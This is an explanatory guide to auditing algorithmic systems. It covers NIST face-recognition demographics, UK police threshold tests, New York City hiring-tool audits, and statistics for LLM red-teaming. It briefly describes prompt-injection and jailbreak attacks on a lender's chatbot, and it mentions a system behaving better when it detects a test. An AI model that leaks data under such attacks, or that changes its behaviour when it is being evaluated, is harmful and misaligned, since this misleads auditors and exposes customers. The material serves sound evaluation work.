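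The *Gender Shades* figures measure how often classifiers assign the wrong gender to a single face. People sometimes quote them as error rates for face recognition, which checks whether two photos show the same person. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) compared the two kinds of error and found that photos that gender classifiers got wrong were less likely than others to produce a false match. However, face recognition was more likely to miss true matches for people with some misclassified photos.

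### What NIST has found in face recognition

Face recognition is the best-measured case of demographic performance, partly because its outcome label is unusually clear. Two photos either show the same person or they don't. Some labels are still wrong. For example, if a database lists one person under two identities, a correct match between two of that person's photos can count as a false positive.

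In 2019 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers. It used about 18 million photos of 8.5 million people from US government databases, and compared results by sex, age, and race or country of birth. Most of the algorithms performed differently for different groups. According to the NIST bulletin on the study, the main result was that false positive rates differed much more between groups than false negative rates did. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100, and false negative rates usually by a factor of less than 3.

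NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes the current test of searches, in which an algorithm looks for one face in a database of about 728,000 border-crossing photos. NIST runs the searches with 858,000 visa-style portraits of adults. The test compares eight groups, formed from two sexes and four regions of birth (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe). NIST uses country of birth in place of ethnicity, which its records lack. The test leaves out age, which also affects the results.

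NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm and applies it to everyone, as a real system usually must because it cannot adjust to the person in the photo. At this threshold, 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database returns a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly two searches in five. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Algorithms differ so much that a buyer who knows only that face recognition "has a bias problem" could choose badly.

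Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the database contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gives the algorithm more chances to falsely match an East Asian woman. If false positives rise in proportion to the number of similar people in the database, the algorithm itself accounts for a factor of about 60.

Error rates that look negligible for a single comparison can become serious in a large search. NIST illustrates this with an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose the algorithm falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database will then return a false match about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though the database contains fewer women. Some algorithms do not follow this arithmetic, so a tester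 should run real searches rather than rely on it.

Error rates also differ widely between demographic groups in one-to-one comparison, which is used to check a traveller's face against a passport. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* covers 50 groups formed from five regions, five age bands and two sexes. At a single threshold, one algorithm falsely matched Nigerian women over 65 with each other about once in 72 comparisons, and Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000.

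NIST condenses such results into summary measures, including the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates. The choice of mean matters when rates vary this much. If three groups each have a false positive rate of 0.2% and a fourth has 40%, the worst rate is about 53 times the geometric mean but only about 4 times the ordinary average, because the 40% pulls that average up. No single measure is enough, since an algorithm that is equally bad for everyone would get a perfect score for equality.

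NIST identifies different causes for each type of error. False negatives depend heavily on the photo. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height captures very tall or short people at an angle. A better camera may solve these problems. Gaps between groups in false positives appear even in excellent photos, and can arise because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups. Critics have objected that NIST's photos are too good to represent real use. That is a fair point about overall accuracy, but it doesn't explain the false positive gaps.

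Some developers have reduced the gaps between demographic groups since 2019. But in *Face Recognition*, a June talk, NIST researcher Grother (2026) reported that false match rates still vary by group for most algorithms submitted to the one-to-one test. He advised buyers to avoid such algorithms or raise the match threshold. NIST's summary recommends setting the threshold based on the group with the highest false positive rate.

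### How the threshold changed the result for UK police

In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published tests that show how the choice of threshold can affect the results. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, reports tests of the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database of about 180,000 photos, and 3,914 for people who were not.

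With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the database also returns a list of faces, all of them wrong. A threshold limits the list to faces that are similar enough. The results at five settings were:

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right person found** | | | | | |
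| Everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 95.3% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| **False positive** | | | | | |
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
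| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. An auditor who tested by ethnicity alone would have missed this difference. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 widens the gap between the rates for Black women and white men from 37 to 63 percentage points, but reduces the ratio between them from 24 to less than 9. A police force could describe the same change as making the disparity much worse or much better, so an auditor should report each group's rate along with any gap or ratio.

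Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test but opened a gap in correct matches, with the software finding 99% of the Asian men and only 83% of the Black men. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, while a false match may bring an innocent person under suspicion. Officers review the candidates before acting, but the laboratory did not test how many false matches they catch.

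The samples were small for such fine comparisons, with only 60 Black women among the volunteers. Volunteers supplied about ten photos each on average, but searches using photos of the same face tend to succeed or fail together, so ten photos of one woman provide much less information than photos of ten women. If the roughly 590 searches for Black women were independent, the standard error of their 9.9% rate would be about 1.2 points. The laboratory reports a standard error of 2.6 points, which gives an interval of about 5% to 15%.

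The laboratory notes that running many tests raises the risk of false alarms, but says it did not need to correct for this. It ran twelve main comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would set the significance threshold at about 0.004. The overall difference in false positives between men and women (p = 0.025) would no longer be significant, but the differences between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men (both p < 0.001) would still be significant.

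The laboratory considers a system equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant, although a system can also qualify in other ways. This definition is harder to defend because a smaller test makes a system more likely to pass. The test found no false positives at a threshold of 0.90, which is reassuring, but if none of 60 Black women had one, the rate among all Black women could still be up to about 5%. The real database, with more than 19 million photos, is also far larger than the one in the test. If false positives increase with database size, as they do for many algorithms, the rates in use could be much higher at the same threshold.

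The number of people affected also depends on whose photos police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false matches. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false matches.

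Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces successfully pressed to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, called it "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the problem earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The National Physical Laboratory has also tested an Idemia algorithm, which, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), is intended for a new national matching service. An auditor of that service should confirm which threshold it uses and test it at that setting.

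### Testing language models with paired inputs

A language model may handle thousands of tasks, often with no record of who the user is and no outcome label. Testers can work without either by writing pairs of requests that differ only in a cue to the person's demographic group, such as a name, a stated trait, a dialect or a language. They then compare the answers. Because everything else is the same, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the cue.

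Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 loan applications, each once under a name that suggests ethnic group A and once under a name that suggests group B. The model makes the same decision on both versions of 940 applications. It approves only the group A version of 42 and only the group B version of 18. The gap in approval rates is (42 − 18) ÷ 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 3.9. If the tester had instead used 1,000 unrelated applications for each group, and the model had approved about half, the margin of error would have been more than 4 points either way, too wide to detect this gap. Pairing narrows the margin because it removes the differences between applicants.

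Some of the 60 disagreements may be random, since a model can answer the same request differently on different runs. The tester should therefore also submit identical copies to measure how often the answers differ by chance. Random variation should favour each name about equally, so the evidence of bias is the imbalance between 42 and 18 rather than the total of 60.

A name can suggest age, religion or social class as well as ethnicity, so a tester should use many names for each group and treat both the names and the applications as samples. When a test varies dialect, speakers of that dialect should confirm that both versions mean the same thing. Translations need the same check. Questions with known answers are best for comparing languages, because the tester can then compare accuracy as well as differences in the replies.

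Some differences in a paired test are justified. A patient's ancestry or sex can be relevant to medical advice, so clinicians need to tell the tester in advance which recommendations should change. The method can also miss unequal treatment that does not depend on the cue. For example, the lender's model wrongly flags 23.3% of creditworthy borrowers in Group B. If the model never receives names, swapping them will not change its output, and the tester can find this error rate only by testing the model on real borrowers' records.

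## What bias audits of hiring tools have found and missed

New York City was the first place to make employers publish demographic test results for commercial AI tools. It passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. Auditors must use real applicants' results when enough records exist.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

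The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion, even if it only screens applications at an early stage. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight would normally fall outside the law.

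The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the ratio compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the ratio compares scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The employer publishes the rates, the ratios and the number of applicants in each group, along with the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

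Two groups can have similar scoring rates but very different selection rates at the employer's own cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25.

The rule also treats small groups oddly. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give the group's size and rate. In one of the city's worked examples, the only ratio below four-fifths is 0.789, for 17 Native American women among 2,571 applicants. They make up 0.7% of the data, so the auditor could omit that ratio. In another example, 4 Pacific Islander women make up 2.4% of 168 applicants, so the auditor must include their ratio of 0.67, even though one more high score among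 them would have raised it to 1.00. JD Supra, a legal publisher, advises caution with ratios from such small samples. The rule would have been better if it had set a minimum number of people instead of a minimum share.

The law sets no pass mark, and according to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it does not require employers to take any specific action based on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Audits do not have to cover age or disability. None of the calculations uses an outcome label, so a tool that picked people at random would probably get excellent ratios. The department sets no standard for statistical significance and does not approve auditors.

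Some of these omissions have a practical defence. An auditor who needs only decisions and demographic records can finish quickly and fairly cheaply. Testing accuracy would require following new employees for months or years, and would still leave out the people the employer rejected. Every auditor also uses the same formula, which gives readers a first common measure. Even without a pass mark, a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant who sues, which also gives employers a reason to decide that their tools fall outside the law.

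### Turning the law into criteria an auditor can check

The rule specifies which ratios auditors must calculate but leaves open many decisions that affect the results. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by Lam and colleagues, addresses those decisions with 14 criteria written for the law. Eight of the criteria concern the statistics, and each has more detailed conditions.

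The company first has to define the tool and justify its choice of data, which should cover no more than the year before the analysis. It then has to justify what it counts as a favourable outcome, since a ratio based on interviews may differ from one based on hires. It must also list every setting customers can change, say which ones affect outcomes, and disclose the settings used in the test.

Several of the criteria require more than the city does. The company must report the uncertainty in its impact ratios and test whether differences in selection rates are statistically significant. If a ratio falls below 0.8, the company must explain why the group is at a disadvantage but doesn't have to remove it. Someone at the company must also be accountable for disparities and have enough influence to change the product. However, the criteria allow a company to infer applicants' race or sex if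 it can justify the method, while the city's guidance forbids inferred data.

Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, which has performed these audits since 2022. They report that almost nothing stops an auditor from winning clients by making the audit easy, or a client from looking for the most lenient auditor. An audit firm that adopts stricter independence rules than the city requires may lose business. Lam and colleagues don't say how often this happens, and a firm with demanding procedures would benefit if the city required them of everyone. Still, the incentive is familiar in accounting, where the PCAOB and other regulators exist partly to counter it.

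The law does at least exclude auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and those with a financial interest in the employer or vendor. Lam and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives no guidance on auditors' independence.

### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 95% of employers for which they found no audit report may not all have broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that a person's judgment carried at least as much weight as the software's. An outsider cannot tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

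In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The fullest account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results. One company can account for several violations, so the 17 may involve fewer than 17 companies.

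According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had not used its own enforcement workbook in these reviews or consulted the city's technology office. These omissions would explain much of the difference between one finding and 17.

Even a careful review of those 32 companies would have missed the most basic violation, failing to publish a required audit, because all 32 had published one. Similarly, a financial auditor who confirms only recorded receivables will miss unrecorded ones. To find the missing employers, the department would need another source. The Comptroller's staff tried federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints that named users or vendors of hiring tools.

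The department relies mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to 311, the city's helpline, never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The city also asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant may have no way of knowing. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

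In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, promising to handle complaints better and review published audits more closely. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

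The department has since gained money, staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November. The commissioner, then ten months into the job, came from federal consumer protection. Algorithmic decision-making is among the early priorities, and the firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. More staff could help the department check published audits properly, but it would still need a way to find employers that publish nothing.

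### How pooling hides a disparity

An employer that follows every rule may still publish a misleading ratio. In the city's example, a vendor combines records from several employers, and the guidance does not require those employers to have used the tool for the same type of job. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for finance and warehouse jobs:

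| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 210 of 700 (30%) | 63 of 300 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse | 240 of 300 (80%) | 420 of 700 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 483 of 1,000 (48.3%) | 1.00 |

Group B's selection rate is less than four-fifths of Group A's in both jobs, but it is higher overall because most of Group B applied for warehouse work, where the tool accepts most people. Group A's pooled ratio is 0.93, which is above the four-fifths threshold, so a reader would see nothing worrying in the pooled row.

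An auditor can correct for this by calculating what each group's rate would be if both groups applied to the two jobs in equal numbers. Group A's rate would be 55% and Group B's 40.5%, a ratio of 0.74. But this correction fails when the gaps run in opposite directions. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, an economist at Chapman University, gives the example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Any average across the jobs will then look balanced, and only separate figures for each job will show the problem.

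*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study to look for such monocultures in real hiring data. It used records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software assesses applicants through online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from people chosen at random from its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

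The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Because they tested hundreds of positions, they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%.

| | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
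|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

All the pooled ratios are well above four-fifths, but about one position in ten had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Dunham reports this as 26% of Black applicants, but the share who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 31%. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Sorting the positions by broad occupation revealed the problem only in architecture and engineering.

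These were not Local Law 144 audits, and most of the data predate the law, but the city's rule would let an auditor pool the records as an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers did. That analysis found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US discrimination law.

The researchers do not know why the disparities arose (Stanford University, 2026). The games contain no obvious demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven of the models and confirmed that the training process was designed to avoid adverse impact. The disparities may have arisen because the people who applied for a given job differed from the people on whom pymetrics had checked the model. If so, an auditor cannot rely on a check made before the tool goes into use.

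The study has other limits. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers think they therefore undercounted the harm. They probably did undercount the people affected, but the true rates could be higher or lower if applicants who reported their race differ from those who didn't. The researchers also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Adverse impact can justify an investigation under US law, but an employer may be able to show that its selection method serves a real business need. Results might also be quite different for a vendor that screens résumés than for one that uses games.

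Pooling data across positions can still help when single positions have too little data. Fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data for the researchers to test results for Black applicants, and a small employer may never have enough for any single job. A ban on pooling would leave such employers with ratios that are mostly noise, or with none. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, as US employment guidelines already do. The city could require separate measurement where there is enough data and accept pooled figures for similar jobs elsewhere. Employers also have a reason to ask vendors for results by position, since the city holds the employer, not the vendor, responsible for the audit.

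Even a ratio for each position would not show what happens to one person across many applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from pymetrics. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average 42% chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 3%. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance affected that person's applications to every employer using pymetrics during that period.

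The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. In that data, rejections at different companies were close to independent. The researchers take this as a sign that relying on a single vendor links the outcomes. I find this comparison less persuasive than the rest of the study, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weaker ones would get more rejections even if every employer used a different vendor.

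### What matched résumés add

Researchers can also test hiring with paired inputs, by submitting comparable résumés under different names. Kline and colleagues did this and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The vacancies were real, so the result describes what employers did, but it doesn't show whether a recruiter or software was responsible.

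Researchers have run the same kind of test on language models, with conflicting results. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores than similarly qualified white men. At a given cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

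*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) also found that models favoured women, but on race it found that they favoured Black candidates over white ones. The gaps appeared when the instructions included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%. Telling the models to avoid bias had seemed to work in simpler tests but failed once these details were present.

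The two experiments used different models, résumés and instructions, so neither result refutes the other. Together they make it hard to defend any general claim about which race language models favor. To learn how a particular employer's tool behaves, an auditor should test the version the employer uses, with its actual instructions and cut-off, and repeat the test when any of these change. This would still not show what recruiters do with the tool's recommendations.

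## Adversarial testing and how to read its results

Bias audits of hiring tools measure what happens when people use the tools as their makers intended. In an adversarial test, or red-team exercise, testers try to make the system fail. The term "red team" comes from war games, in which the red team plays the enemy. For example, an auditor might test whether an outsider could trick the lender's chatbot into revealing another customer's account details.

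### Threat model and definition of failure

The auditor begins with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and time they have. For the chatbot, the attacker might be a fraudster with an ordinary customer login and a few evenings to spend, or an employee who can read the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot may withstand the fraudster but not the employee, so a finding that it "resisted attack" means little unless the auditor specifies the attacker.

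NIST, the US institute that tests face recognition, also publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. An auditor can use its categories to check that the plan has not left out a whole kind of attack:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | An applicant disguises debts to get under the threshold |
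| Poisoning | Corrupts the data from which a model learns | A broker files false repayment records |
| Privacy | Extracts information about the training data or the model | A rival works out whether a given person was in the loan data |
| Direct prompting | Words a request so that a language model ignores its rules | A customer talks the chatbot into showing another account |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in material the system will read | An uploaded document contains orders for the chatbot |
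| Supply chain | Tampers with a component the developer gets from elsewhere | A downloaded model has a hidden fault |

A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Most research on measuring attacks concerns jailbreaks.

The auditor has to define a failure before the attacks begin. For the chatbot, the auditor can add fictitious customers to a test copy of the database and fail any reply that contains any part of their records. This makes it clear whether a leak occurred, without putting real customers' data at risk.

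Harmful advice is much harder to define. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at 160 requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of AI companies' usage policies. Some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. A model that answers most of these requests may be safe, even though the earlier study's method would give it a high attack success rate.

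### Testers, budget and retesting

Security specialists know how systems break and can adapt when an attack fails. Members of an affected community can recognize an insult or stereotype that a specialist would miss. Automated attackers, which are often language models, can make thousands of attempts overnight, but they produce far more replies than people can read, so another program usually has to score them. The auditor should choose the mix of testers based on the threat model. For the chatbot, the auditor would want specialists, an automated attacker, and speakers of every language the lender's customers speak.

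The auditor also sets a budget of attempts, hours or computing power. Two hours of testing cannot show what a criminal group could do with months. Testers should record every attempt, including failures, because nobody can calculate a success rate from the successes alone.

A person or a program must then score each reply. Since a chatbot can respond differently to the same words, testers should repeat their attacks to learn how reliably the successful ones work and whether the failed ones can work on another try.

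After the developer fixes a fault, the testers repeat the attack, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the fix worked. If the attack used to work 20% of the time, there is about an 11% chance that ten attempts in a row would fail even if the fix did nothing. It takes 14 failed attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Testers should also try variants of the attack, because the developer may have blocked only the exact wording in the report. They should include some ordinary requests too, because a chatbot that refuses everybody would pass any test for leaks. Some schemes, such as AIUC-1, schedule retests, but changes to the system can make a retest necessary much sooner. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

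### What random trials can establish

An auditor who samples ordinary requests at random wants to know how often normal use fails. Suppose 300 independent requests produce no failures. By the same arithmetic as for payment approvals, the chance of such a clean run at a true failure rate of 1% would be

0.99^300 = 4.9%.

If about 300 adversarial trials produce no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of clean trials. Lower limits require many more trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that it takes 2,995 clean trials to establish a rate below 0.1% and nearly 30,000 for 0.01%.

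An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is

1 − 0.995^200 = 63%.

The same chatbot could pass the auditor's test. With a failure rate of 0.5%, it would get through 300 random requests without a failure about 22% of the time. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

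Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, that the system stays the same throughout, and that the scorer makes no mistakes. The auditor's calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the claim covers. Testers often break the independence assumption by writing many versions of a few templates. Suppose the 300 requests consist of 12 templates with 25 versions each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 88 independent requests. The upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur points out that this is only an approximation, but ignoring the clustering would be worse.

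The attacker's chance of success also depends on how the failures behind a 0.5% average are distributed. The system may fail on every request about once in 200 tries, in which case an attacker can repeat one request until it works. Or it may fail every time on one request in 200 and never on the rest. Repeating a request then doesn't help, but an attacker who tries 200 different ones has the same 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time.

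Neither calculation puts an upper limit on how well a new attack could work. The clean sample can't cover a technique invented next month, which might work on the first attempt. The 63% applies only if each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, but a real attacker learns from each reply and drops whatever isn't working.

For the same reason, 100 attempts by one expert are not 100 independent trials if each attempt builds on the last. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a different tester to start again without the first tester's notes.

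A campaign that finds nothing can still be good evidence of safety if the testers usually break unsafe systems. Suppose an auditor thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptably safe, and the testers would break 90% of unsafe chatbots and 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail to break this one, the probability that it is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. If they would break 85% of acceptable chatbots too, it falls only to 40%. The auditor can estimate how often the testers would break unsafe chatbots by giving them a system with a known weakness. Kaur notes that AI laboratories often build such systems but rarely report how often their testers succeed against them. The estimate will be too high if the real system behaves better when it detects a test.

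### Why attack success rates are often not comparable

Researchers usually summarize an adversarial test as an attack success rate. This rate is often the share of goals the tester achieved, not the share of attempts that worked, so it rises when the tester gets more attempts at each goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on the same model. The new method had a success rate of 89% and the established one 31%. But the researchers who ran the comparison sampled 392 responses for each goal with the new method and used a program to pick the most promising one, while they sampled only one response with the established method. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The new method may still be better, but these figures don't establish that.

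Repeating a plain request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. An earlier study reported that one model complied with 31% of 160 requests when testers asked each one once, without any trick. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model each question 50 times at a high temperature, which makes answers more random, and got at least one compliant answer to 83% of the requests. The best of the earlier study's 17 jailbreaks scored 88% with about 50 attempts, but the two teams used different scorers, so the five-point difference is uncertain. A company that advertises a defence against sophisticated jailbreaks should therefore also report how its system responds when someone repeats the same request many times.

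Even with equal budgets, two tests can have different goals or count different things. Kaur cites a disclosure about Claude 2, a 2023 model from the AI company Anthropic, reporting that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so 1.2% is the rate per prompt. A reader cannot work out the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

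*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. To compare two systems, an auditor should give the same testers the same goals and budget for both, and check the scorer separately on each.

### How often automated scorers are wrong

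Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four automated scorers on 596 responses that people had already labelled. One was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were small general-purpose language models instructed to act as graders. Recall is the share of truly harmful responses that a scorer flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The last column is derived from Gao's figures.

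| Scorer | Recall | Precision | Responses it would count as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A developer using the last scorer could report a 3% success rate for attacks that people judged successful 45% of the time. Gao did not tune the language models' prompts, so better wording might have improved the models' recall.

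Larger models and more structured methods seem to make scoring more accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scoring methods on two sets of human-labelled responses, using the same 27-billion-parameter model for the five that needed one. The best method, JADES, divides a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Methods that asked for a single overall verdict generally did worse. The developers of JADES also built the first dataset, which might have favoured it, but JADES also performed best on the second. Both sets are only in English, so the results may not hold for other languages.

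As with the lender's model, accuracy can make a scorer look better than it is. In Mu's second set, only 73 of the 330 responses were successful attacks. A method called JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on this set, but more than a third of the responses it flagged were harmless.

When real failures are rare, false positives can also inflate the reported failure rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chatbot replies are real failures, and a scorer catches all 10 but also flags about 57 of the 990 harmless replies, a false positive rate of 5.8%. The reported failure rate will be 6.7% instead of 1%. People can check the 67 flagged replies in an afternoon. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because the flagged replies won't include any failures the scorer missed.

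Gao suggests correcting a reported rate by multiplying it by the scorer's precision. That works on Gao's own data, where nearly half the responses were harmful, but it can go badly wrong elsewhere because precision falls when failures are rare. The HarmBench classifier's false positive rate on those data was about 16%. On a system with a true failure rate of 2%, it would report about 17.6%, and multiplying by its precision would give 14.7%. A formula that follows from the analysis by Chouldechova and colleagues does better:

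true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Here the formula gives (0.176 − 0.16) ÷ (0.974 − 0.16), or about 2%. This answer depends on the accuracy of the two error rates, which can change from one system to another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the scorer is 80% accurate on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so one system appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

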